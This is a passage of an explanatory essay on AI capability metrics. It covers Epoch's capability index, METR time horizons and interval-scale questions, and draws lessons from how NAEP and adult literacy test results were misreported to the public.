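For work that is easy to check, the required success rate falls in between. If a program's tests reliably catch errors and the model's attempts are independent, a model that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. A 50% threshold is best for tracking progress because its position on the scale can be estimated most precisely and doesn't depend on the slope.

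No single success rate can serve all these readers, but a map can show several. The National Research Council recommends showing that people at every level have some chance of success on each item, and it reproduces a chart that places each task at four rates. Identifying a country in a short article is at 81 on the literacy scale for a 35% chance of success, 102 for 50%, 123 for 65% and 149 for 80%. An AI map could do the same by drawing each task as a bar. On the ECI, ARC-AGI's bar would run from 139 at a 20% expected score to 152 at 80%, and WeirdML's would run from 128 to 163.

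## Whether equal distances on a scale are equal gains in capability

On the ECI, ARC-AGI's bar would be 13 points long and WeirdML's 35, but those lengths are comparable only if a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. A scale with equal units is called an interval scale, such as Celsius, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

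Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale. It states in its FAQ that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150, and that a change in the slope of the trend means faster or slower progress. It acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI.

Gregory Lewis disputes Epoch's claim in *General capability*, an essay posted on the EA Forum in August 2026. Lewis accepts that a higher score usually means a better model, but argues that no current measure of AI, including the ECI, Elo ratings and time horizons, shows how much better.

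### Where the intervals come from

The ECI converts benchmark percentages into distances with the same formula that places a question on an item map. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a model needs 1.9 more ECI points to go from 50% to 60%, and 5.8 more to go from 85% to 95%. The second gain counts three times as much because Epoch uses a logistic curve, which flattens near the top. If expected scores rose in a straight line until they hit 100%, the two gains would be equal.

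Ho and colleagues tried a straight line of this kind, cut off at 0% and 100%. Lewis points out that it fit the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess organizers replaced the normal curve in their rating formula with a logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. On AI benchmarks, the curves differ most at very low and very high scores, where the data are noisy.

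Lewis considers the choice between these curves a fairly minor problem, because the broad trend looks similar with either. Even replacing each ECI score with the model's rank barely changes the trend, since scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97. But a high correlation doesn't make the distances right. Ranks are a terrible measure of distance, because a company could add a hundred ranks by releasing a hundred slightly different models.

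The more serious problem is that the ECI uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Benchmarks can differ in difficulty and slope, but on any one benchmark, going from 50% to 67% counts as much as going from 80% to 89%, because both double the odds of success. Lewis doubts this holds for every benchmark, and finds that some fit the curve better than others.

Without a shared shape, the scores determine only the order of the models. Take any function g that stretches the scale unevenly but keeps the order, and replace each ability C with g(C). If f was a benchmark's old curve, its new curve is

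expected score = f(g⁻¹(new ability))

where g⁻¹ undoes the stretch. Every model has the same expected score on every benchmark as before, so no benchmark result can show which version of the scale is correct. Mokken scaling, an older method from psychometrics, accepts this limit. It assumes only that success becomes more likely as ability rises, and it ranks test-takers without measuring the distances between them.

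Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, list Mokken scaling among several ways to define ability. They consider none strictly better than the others and want evaluators to state which one they use. The choice can matter because two models with the same percentage correct can get different ability estimates under IRT if they fail items with different slopes.

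### The same order with different gaps

Two uneven stretches of the ECI show how much the distances can change. On the expanded scale, the number doubles every ten ECI points:

expanded = 100 × 2^((ECI − 150)/10)

On the compressed scale, every ten ECI points halve the distance to a ceiling of 600:

compressed = 600 − 100 × 2^((150 − ECI)/10)

The rows in italics are entries from an item map, placed where a model's expected score is 65%.

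| Model or item | ECI | Expanded | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 19 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 25 | 200 |
| *ARC-AGI* | 148 | 87 | 485 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 100 | 500 |
| *WeirdML* | 153 | 123 | 519 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 373 | 573 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 528 | 581 |

The order is the same in every column, and GPT-5 is always above ARC-AGI and below WeirdML, but the relative sizes of the gaps change. On the ECI, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Astra. The second gap is more than three times the first on the expanded scale, and only a quarter of it on the compressed scale. Fable 5.2's lead over Astra is twice the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 on the expanded scale, and less than 3% of it on the compressed scale.

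People's impressions of the models don't clearly support the ECI's distances. Many people found GPT-5's advance over GPT-4 less impressive than GPT-4's advance over GPT-3, although Ho and colleagues estimated that it may have been twice as large. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data had distorted the older scores. Lewis has a simpler explanation, that there is no reason to expect distances derived from modeling assumptions to match what impresses people.

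### What ten points do to the odds

Epoch's claim has one exact meaning. Under the logistic formula, ten more ECI points multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever on the scale the model starts. That factor is e^(10a) for a benchmark with slope a, so it differs between benchmarks, from 8.2 for ARC-AGI to 2.2 for WeirdML, for example.

The Rasch model, a simpler form of IRT, removes that difference by requiring every item to have the same slope. A ten-point gain then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. If items fit the model, equal distances therefore have a common meaning in terms of odds. This is one reply to the psychologist Joel Michell, who objects that psychometricians assume mental traits are quantities without demonstrating it.

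Michell also finds it strange that such models could not recover distances if every item were perfectly precise. If everyone above an item's difficulty passed it and everyone below failed it, the answers would reveal only the order of the items and test-takers. Lewis isn't sure this objection is fair, because an item that people sometimes pass and sometimes fail can provide more information than one with a sharp cutoff.

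Epoch could try to build a Rasch version of the ECI by keeping only benchmarks with similar slopes, which would mean dropping ARC-AGI or WeirdML. But if Epoch chose benchmarks because they fit the model, their fit couldn't show that the model is right. Even if the fit were perfect, the scale would measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Lewis calls this "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because doubling the odds of solving mathematics problems needn't mean being twice as good at mathematics.

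### A straight line and an exponential

The ECI scores of the best models have risen in nearly a straight line, with a bend in 2024, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. The two charts are close to being the same chart with different vertical axes, though one suggests steady improvement and the other explosive growth.

Ho and colleagues found that they could predict a model's horizon from its capability score on their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65:

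horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Taking logarithms gives

ln(horizon) = 3.69C − 4.58

so the capability score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the log horizons. A model needs about 0.19 more units to double its horizon, which is 4.5 points on the ECI and close to Epoch's rule of five. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, enough to multiply the horizon by 7.6 each year.

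METR's formula helps explain the match, because it uses the logarithm of a model's horizon as its ability. Lewis shows that this ability closely follows the plain share of METR's tasks that the model solves. Each additional 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the share solved means exponential growth in the horizon in hours.

The exponential growth is still a real finding, because METR measured how long the tasks take people and could have found a different pattern. But Lewis suspects that it has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as tasks get harder, while a more skilled person needs a constant fraction of that time. Research on human response times supports this. In a widely used model that Jo and Wilson describe, the logarithm of the time rises with how demanding the question is and falls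 with the person's speed. If Lewis is right, an AI model whose ability improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon.

Lewis reposted the essay on LessWrong as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A reader there objected that taking the logarithm of the horizon already produces the straight lines Lewis wants. Lewis replied that a logarithmic axis makes a chart easier to read but doesn't show whether capability grows in proportion to the horizon or to its logarithm.

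The economic argument for measuring capability in hours is that employers pay by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. Lewis takes this argument seriously but finds that task length and economic value have been only loosely related so far. Time horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, yet METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%.

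### One release against all earlier progress

Counting in hours also makes the latest models look like implausibly large advances. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute increase was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

Lewis's figures agree with METR's. Lewis's figure of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 is 8% lower than METR's January estimate of 320, a difference that fits the statistical correction METR made in March. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, or 720 minutes.

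The estimates are too uncertain to support the comparison on their own. The lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, only 25 minutes above the estimate for Opus 4.5. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for having wide intervals and too few long tasks. The comparison also depends on the success rate. At 80%, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is only 40% as large as all the progress before it.

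The same argument applies to any other pair of models where the horizon more than doubles, because the increase is then larger than the entire earlier horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had more than doubled the horizon of Opus 4.1 at both success rates, and those estimates are less uncertain.

Measured in doublings, the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 (6.4) was much larger than the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (1.3). That matches most people's sense of the two changes better, but it doesn't prove that doublings are the right unit. Lewis acknowledges that our sense of ability might itself be logarithmic, as our sense of brightness and loudness roughly is.

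### Whether progress sped up in 2024

It is harder to tell whether progress changed pace than to rank models. On the expanded scale in the table above, a model series that gained ten ECI points every year would appear to accelerate the whole time. To conclude that AI progress sped up in 2024, we need some confidence that a point represents the same gain in capability below the 2024 level as above it.

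Ho and colleagues looked for a bend in the capability scores of the best models and found one in April 2024. Progress rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they ran their test on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

Other evidence also suggests that progress accelerated. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. METR found signs that the doubling time of its horizons had shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a 1.75-fold acceleration. Epoch also found an acceleration in an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, the only individual benchmark it checked.

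Lewis suggests that the benchmarks may have produced part of this acceleration. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the mild penalty in the ECI's fit that pulls slopes towards zero.

A change in the tests could look like a change in the models. Suppose reasoning improves by a steady 20 points a year and everything else by a steady 8. An index that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight rises by 11 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to three-quarters, the index rises by 17 points a year. IRT can account for steeper slopes when it estimates ability, but it can't fully correct for a change in which ability the tests measure.

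METR's tasks may have a similar break between two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Progress sped up at about the time models finished the short actions and moved on to the projects. Success on a long project should also respond more sharply to ability, because many steps have to go right. With 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate of the whole project from 36% to 67%.

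One of Lewis's checks supports this idea. When Lewis edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%. METR fits one slope to all the tasks, and perfect results on the short ones make that slope steeper, so the curve crosses 50% at a shorter task. A model that became more reliable at easy tasks could therefore appear less capable.

Lewis calls the case against a real acceleration far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks could be steeper without distorting the ECI, since the formula estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. The estimated slopes of the older benchmarks may also be too low, because Epoch has little data on those benchmarks or because recent models score near the maximum on them. Lewis didn't refit the index with only older or only newer benchmarks, partly because less data could hide a real change.

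The mathematics index is weak evidence against Lewis's explanation, because only one of its benchmarks dates from before 2024. WeirdML is a cleaner test, because its tasks stayed the same while the models improved. Its steady trend counts against an equal speed-up in all areas, but it is only one benchmark. A speed-up mainly in mathematics and multi-step reasoning would fit the results better.

The sudden bend also limits what an uneven scale can explain. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. To produce the bend, the size of a point would have to change abruptly at the level the best models had reached in early 2024. A sudden switch to new benchmarks could cause such a change, though the data may be too noisy to distinguish a corner from a gradual curve.

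Neither Epoch nor METR appears to have published a reply to Lewis. In the essay, Lewis thanks Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote Epoch's original paper on the index, for comments on a draft, and notes that such help doesn't imply agreement. A commenter on the essay's EA Forum page wrote that "basically everyone" who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis, but didn't name anyone.

### A year's growth on the NAEP scale

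Educators have long wanted to convert test points into years of school. The blogger Bob Somerby used a popular rule that ten points on NAEP's reading scale equal one year. Black fourth-graders had gained 12 points since 1998, so Somerby estimated their progress at 1.2 years, but he warned that the rule was very rough.

Converting score differences into grade levels can make a small change look dramatic. Between 1984 and 1986, the chance that a 17-year-old would answer a NAEP reading question correctly fell by about 3%. Analysts divided the gap between the average scores of 13- and 17-year-olds by four to estimate one grade level, and concluded that 17-year-olds had lost "a full grade level".

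Thissen (2012) explains the mistake in *Validity Issues Involved in Cross-Grade Statements About NAEP Results*, a paper for a panel formed by the American Institutes for Research. Students' scores typically rise more slowly as they get older, so a year of growth near the end of school is less than a quarter of that four-year gap. Thissen still thinks the ten-point rule is roughly right for reading. Other tests suggest gains of about 8 points a year in reading around eighth grade and about 17 in mathematics around fourth grade.

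NAEP could support a statement about a year's growth with a simple but expensive study. It would also give the fourth-grade test to third- and fifth-graders, and the eighth-grade test to seventh-graders, then compare the average scores. Thissen guesses that NAEP would need to repeat the study about once every ten years. The growth it measured could also differ between weak and strong students. In the 2009 mathematics results, eighth-graders scored 34 points higher than fourth-graders at the 10th percentile, but 54 points higher at the 90th.

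The study would directly measure how far apart two neighboring grades are, so it wouldn't require an interval scale. Comparisons across four years of school are riskier, since the tests cover different material. Thissen borrows the psychometrician Wendy Yen's comparison of scales that span several grades to a folding ruler, which has straight sections but can bend at the hinges.

Statements about AI progress also differ in whether they assume equal intervals. "Open-weight models are six to seven months behind" depends mainly on when closed models reached a given score, and those dates are the same on all three scales in the table. The fifteen months between the releases of GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 don't depend on the scale either. But converting Fable 5.2's 24-point lead into twenty months of progress assumes that points are the same size throughout that range. So does any forecast that extends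 the ECI trend.

### What an item map adds

Item maps don't make equal distances on a scale equal gains in capability. Thissen quotes Edward Haertel, who asked in 1991 in what sense the distance between NAEP's descriptions of 200 and 250 was the same as the distance between its descriptions of 250 and 300. Thissen agrees that "it is difficult to see an interval scale in verbal performance descriptions". The spacing comes from the statistical model, and the descriptions are attached to scores the model has already spaced.

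Counting the questions between two scores doesn't measure the gain in capability either, because test developers decide how many questions to write at each level. If NAEP added 50 questions between 200 and 250, students at 250 would be no further ahead of students at 200.

An item map can instead show what each gain consists of. Over the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, success on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 7% to 87%. Over roughly the next 19 points, up to Astra, the best result on FrontierMath's fourth tier rose from about 5% to 97.6%. A high-school mathematics teacher might care more about the first change and a research mathematician about the second. Both can see what they are comparing, even if they disagree about which gain is larger. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking key milestones and comparing models' outputs side by side to show how much the models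 have improved.

Lewis concedes that people can often judge which of two gaps is larger, even without a unit. Most would agree, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Epoch could use an item map to test its own claim in this way. It could hide the scores, show experts the tasks that models learned to do between 100 and 110 and those they learned between 140 and 150, and ask which change is more impressive. If the experts had no consistent preference across many such pairs, Epoch would have some evidence that its ten-point gains are equally impressive.

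## What readers take the descriptions to mean

Most people who come across a capability score will read only a sentence or two about it in the news, and even a correct description can mislead them. Newspapers and magazines have reported NAEP's anchor descriptions since at least 1990, so researchers have been able to check how readers understood them.

### The 1990 mathematics results in the press

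NAEP described its 1990 mathematics results using both anchor points and the new achievement levels. Koretz and Deibert of the RAND Corporation reviewed many newspaper and magazine articles to see how writers had used each. Both kinds of description were popular. The articles seemed clear, but many were simplistic or wrong.

Some errors depended on the format. Writers who printed a sample question for an anchor point often confused the share of students who had reached that point with the usually much higher share who had answered the question correctly. With achievement levels, writers presented targets as things students could already do, and they rarely mentioned that the levels rested on judgment. With both formats, they wrote as though students either could or couldn't do what a description listed, and neither format was clearly safer. A later version of the study, *Setting Standards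 and Interpreting Achievement* (Koretz and Deibert, 1995), suggests that some of the mistakes came from reporting results as the share of students who reach a few standards, so more careful journalists might have made some of them too.

Richard Jaeger's review of NAEP's reporting, in the National Center for Education Statistics' *NAEP Validity Studies* (2003), gives an example from *Newsweek*. In 1990 the magazine printed an anchor question for a score of 300 and wrote that 15.9% of 13-year-olds and 51.1% of 17-year-olds had answered questions like it correctly. But NAEP hadn't given the question to any 13-year-olds, and 74.1% of the 17-year-olds had got it right. The 51.1% was presumably the share of 17-year-olds who scored 300 or more. Specialists, including a reporter for *Education Week*, a newspaper about schools, made the same kind of mistake.

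The measurement researchers Robert Linn and Stephen Dunbar reviewed such errors in 1992. They concluded that the correct reading of anchor items might be "too complicated for their intended purpose" of giving the scale more meaning. They called the confusion a major threat to NAEP's validity.

### The New York Times and the 80% rule

In September 1993, a New York Times headline announced that half of American adults "can't read or handle arithmetic". The article covered the 1992 adult literacy survey, which counted people as able to do a task only if they had an 80% chance of success. The article printed three sample tasks and said that about half of those tested couldn't answer anything harder.

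Kolstad compared that claim with the survey's data. For the sample reading task, about an appliance repair, 52% of adults had reached 275, the score that the 80% rule required, but 72% had answered the question correctly. An adult who scored 274 had nearly an 80% chance of getting the sample right and only a slightly smaller chance on a slightly harder task, even though the claim implied that such a person couldn't manage anything harder than the sample.

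The two percentages also show how many people the article misdescribed. Even if every adult at or above 275 had answered the sample correctly, they would account for only 52 of the 72 percentage points. The other 20 points must come from the 48% of adults who scored lower:

minimum success rate below the cutoff = (72 − 52)/48 = 42%

If the adults above the cutoff succeeded 90% of the time, those below it succeeded just over half the time. By the same calculation, at least 47% of the 17-year-olds who scored below 300 answered Newsweek's question correctly.

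Readers can also mistake the 80% for the share of a level's tasks that someone has to get right. The survey's third level had eleven reading tasks and began at a score of 276. Kolstad imagined a person who correctly answers every task in the two lower levels, nine of the eleven in level 3, and none above. That person gets more than 80% of the level 3 tasks right but scores only 268. Answering all eleven correctly would raise the score to 277, just enough to reach level 3.

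Readers may mistake the share of students who reached Proficient for the share who solved a sample problem. A reporter can make this mistake unlikely by giving two success rates in the same sentence, one for all test-takers and one for students at the Proficient level. Education Week's *NAEP* (1997) does this after a sample question, reporting that 48% of all test-takers and 73% of students at the Proficient level answered it correctly.

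### From a few questions to a whole subject

A reader who knows the right percentages can still generalize too far. "Can perform computations with fractions" covers an enormous number of possible questions, but the description is based only on the few that were on the test. Jaeger points out that minor changes in a question's format or content can shift its success rate, which makes any statement about the whole category doubtful. He adds that the skills in such a summary may not represent everything the test covered at that level.

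In 1991 the measurement specialist Robert Forsyth objected that NAEP's descriptions of its 1986 proficiency scales were too ill-defined for valid interpretation. If a description doesn't make clear where a skill ends, different readers will put the boundary in different places.

*Mapping Test Items to the 1992 NAEP Mathematics Achievement Level Descriptions* (Sugrue, Novak and colleagues, 1995) tested whether this happens. The researchers, at the testing research center CRESST, thought the 1992 descriptions closely resembled the ones Forsyth had criticized. They split the descriptions into single statements, 18 for fourth grade, 31 for eighth and 35 for twelfth. For each grade, six current or former mathematics teachers marked which statements applied to each question. The teachers worked alone for about seven hours and didn't know that the statements came from different achievement levels.

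The table gives the share of questions for which enough teachers agreed on at least one statement.

| Grade | Questions | All six agreed | At least five agreed | At least four agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 178 | 26% | 54% | 84% |
| 8 | 211 | 45% | 86% | 99% |
| 12 | 208 | 15% | 42% | 84% |

Statements that named no specific mathematics caused the most trouble. The fourth-grade teachers split three against three over one of them, about using problem-solving strategies, on 62 of the 178 questions. One teacher wrote that telling a "simple" real-world problem from a "routine" one "drove me wild". The eighth-grade teachers also matched 20 of the questions that appeared in the tests for several grades to higher levels than the fourth-grade teachers had, although such questions should count as equally or less advanced for older students.

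Sugrue and colleagues then looked at how students did on the questions matched to each level. They wanted a median success rate of at least 65% among students at that level and below 50% among students one level down. In some cases, the median was under 50% even among students at that level. In many cases, students did at least as well on questions matched to a higher level as on those matched to their own. The researchers concluded that the published descriptions weren't valid accounts of what students could do.

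The second result matters less for anchor descriptions, which start from students' actual answers, but the first applies to any description in similar language. The method was somewhat harsh, since it split up sentences and kept the teachers from discussing them. But newspaper readers don't discuss the wording with experts either, and most of them know less about school mathematics. An AI item map that credits models with "complex reasoning" or "real-world problem solving" would invite the same disagreements.

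### The reply from NAEP

The National Assessment Governing Board commissioned a defense of the achievement levels from Anne Davidson. In *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*, she argues that the methods for setting the levels are defensible, that the descriptions are defensible accounts of what students at each level know and can do, and that the levels relate to other outcomes. For example, students at higher levels are more likely to go on to college.

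For the second claim, Davidson relies largely on studies that compared the descriptions with students' results. She finds that the studies support some confidence in the descriptions for every subject and grade except twelfth-grade mathematics, where a 2022 review raised doubts about the Advanced level. Her examples of current wording also avoid two of the old problems. Eighth-graders at the Proficient level "likely can" convert measurements within the same system or measure a length to the nearest half unit. "Likely" allows for failures, and the tasks are specific enough that two teachers should agree on which questions they cover.

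This is a good answer to the complaint that the descriptions don't fit the test, but it doesn't show that the public understands them. Davidson also notes that her report is not an independent evaluation.

Other researchers proposed showing readers more of the subject. Robert Mislevy discussed a "market basket", a representative set of questions that NAEP would publish with students' results, so that readers could see what the test covers and leaves out. Darrell Bock wanted NAEP to write a very large set of questions covering every part of a subject, divide it at random and publish one half before the test. Students would answer questions from the secret half, and NAEP would report how much of the full set they could answer. With AI, the published half would probably end up in the training data of later models. But any advantage those models had on the published half over the secret half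 would measure how much this training had raised their scores.

A 1962 proposal by Robert Ebel addresses the all-or-nothing reading. Ebel suggested publishing a ten-question test with a table showing, for each score on the full scale, how many of 100 test-takers with that score would get each number of questions right. Suppose a model has an independent 65% chance of solving each of ten sample tasks. In 100 attempts at all ten, it would solve eight or more about 26 times, five or fewer about 25 times, and all ten about once. Someone who sees the same tasks in a list headed "what this model can do" would expect it to solve all ten every time. Jaeger doubted that Ebel's table would satisfy policymakers, because they would want a single expected score without the uncertainty.

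### What readers like and what they understand

State testing directors and curriculum specialists told the researcher Evelyn Hawkins in 1995 that they preferred achievement levels to anchor points and found them easier to understand. Newspaper writers had also found the levels easy to use but had often misinterpreted them. So someone building an AI capability index won't learn much about which chart readers interpret correctly by asking which one they like best.

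For *Are NAEP executive summary reports understandable*, Hambleton and Slater (1997) interviewed 59 policymakers and educators, asking them to interpret a summary of the 1992 NAEP mathematics results. Nearly all could generally follow the text, but many made basic mistakes, especially with the tables. According to Jaeger's account of the study, nine in ten already knew about NAEP, and almost half had taken more than one statistics course. A warning aimed at beginners isn't enough, because readers with this background also made mistakes. Hambleton and Slater recommended simpler summaries and testing every chart and table on readers before publication.

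Readers also find meaning in tiny differences. When North Carolina's average fourth-grade reading score rose by two points between 1992 and 1994, the state's head of schools credited a new curriculum and testing system. Jaeger calls this a classic case of making much of nothing. Readers could easily overinterpret a two-point lead on the ECI in the same way. Epoch's probabilities that one model is more capable than another are a better way to express such a lead.

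The Governing Board stated in 1993 that achievement levels make NAEP's results more understandable to the public. A National Academies committee later looked for evidence of this. It reported in *Interpretations and Uses of NAEP Achievement Levels* (2017) that it couldn't locate any studies designed to support the claim, and that it found little evidence that users understand what "Proficient" means. On the results page the committee examined, readers could get the definition only by clicking on a question mark, and nothing told them to do so. The committee also criticized NAEP's materials for having no list of dos and don'ts.

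Davidson warns against the common mistake of reading the percentage of students at Proficient as the percentage at grade level. The data can't support that reading, because American states set their own expectations for each grade and have no common definition of grade level. Communicating test results clearly is an old problem. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 13* (2026), from a standard handbook, quotes Ronald Hambleton's 2002 remark that much more effort and success had gone into building sound tests than into communicating their results.

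### The same mistakes with AI scores

These studies are about school and literacy tests, so they are indirect evidence of how readers interpret AI scores. But AI scores come with similar descriptions, and each way of anchoring a score can lead readers to a different mistake.

When levels are named after human tiers, readers may take a test score to mean that a model can do a job. The reader who reminded the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that experts still have jobs also blamed its choice of names, and said the study really showed that models were managing increasingly complex tasks. The Lab had included a note that scoring at "Domain Expert level" doesn't mean a model can replace experts, because real work involves ambiguity, social context and long stretches of revision, which benchmarks deliberately remove. The study's summary also limited the result to technical and scientific benchmark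 skills, though the Lab conceded that it had perhaps put this too briefly. A label as strong as "expert" should include the limit, as in "expert score on multiple-choice science questions".

The hours in a time horizon are those a skilled person would need for the work, but readers can easily mistake them for how long a model can work by itself. The title of Donahue's article, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, could give that impression. Readers may also infer from the hours that a model can do a person's job. A headline such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* leaves out the success rate and the kind of work. METR partly corrects this by making a comparison to a new hire or a freelancer and warning that horizons differ widely between fields.

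Readers who treat the horizon as a limit make the same mistake as the New York Times. GPT-5 still has about a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon, and the same chance of failing a task half as long.

Comparing a new model with a reference model encourages readers to apply everything they remember about the reference model to the new one. Someone who hears that a new model is "level with GPT-5" may expect it to write, program and follow instructions like GPT-5, even though the two share only an overall score. An index can correct this by adding scores for separate subjects and naming the exact version and reasoning setting of the reference model.

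Readers of an item map may generalize from the sample tasks to everything that resembles them, which is the risk Forsyth saw in NAEP. If a model wins Slay the Spire, for example, they may assume it is good at strategy in general. A map could counter this by listing several different kinds of task near each score, along with one that readers would expect the model to do but that it usually fails. For GPT-5.5, that could be a visual problem that people find easy, such as counting the separate regions in an image.

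The table gives a short and a fuller statement for each kind of anchor. The new model in the second row is imaginary.

| Anchor | Short statement | Fuller statement |
|---|---|---|
| Item map | Models at 150 can do ARC-AGI. | Models at 150 are expected to score about 72% on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, but individual models can differ a lot. |
| Reference model | The new model matches GPT-5. | The new model has the same overall score as GPT-5 at medium effort. It is better at programming and worse at mathematics. |
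| Time horizon | Claude Opus 4.5 can do five-hour tasks. | Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds at about half of software tasks that take a skilled newcomer five hours, and at 80% of those that take 27 minutes. |
| Human tier | AI has overtaken chemists. | On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry, the best model scored 81% and people with PhDs in chemistry scored 43%. |

Reporters may cut the fuller statements down to the short ones. As another remedy, Jaeger suggested that NAEP print examples of wrong interpretations next to its results, but he added that nobody knew whether this would work.

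An index builder could test this at little cost by showing each version to a random half of a group of readers. It could then ask them how many of ten similar tasks the model would complete, whether it would ever succeed at a harder one, and whether it could take over a particular job. If half of the short statement's readers misunderstood it, about 90 readers per version would give the builder an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 30% with the other version.
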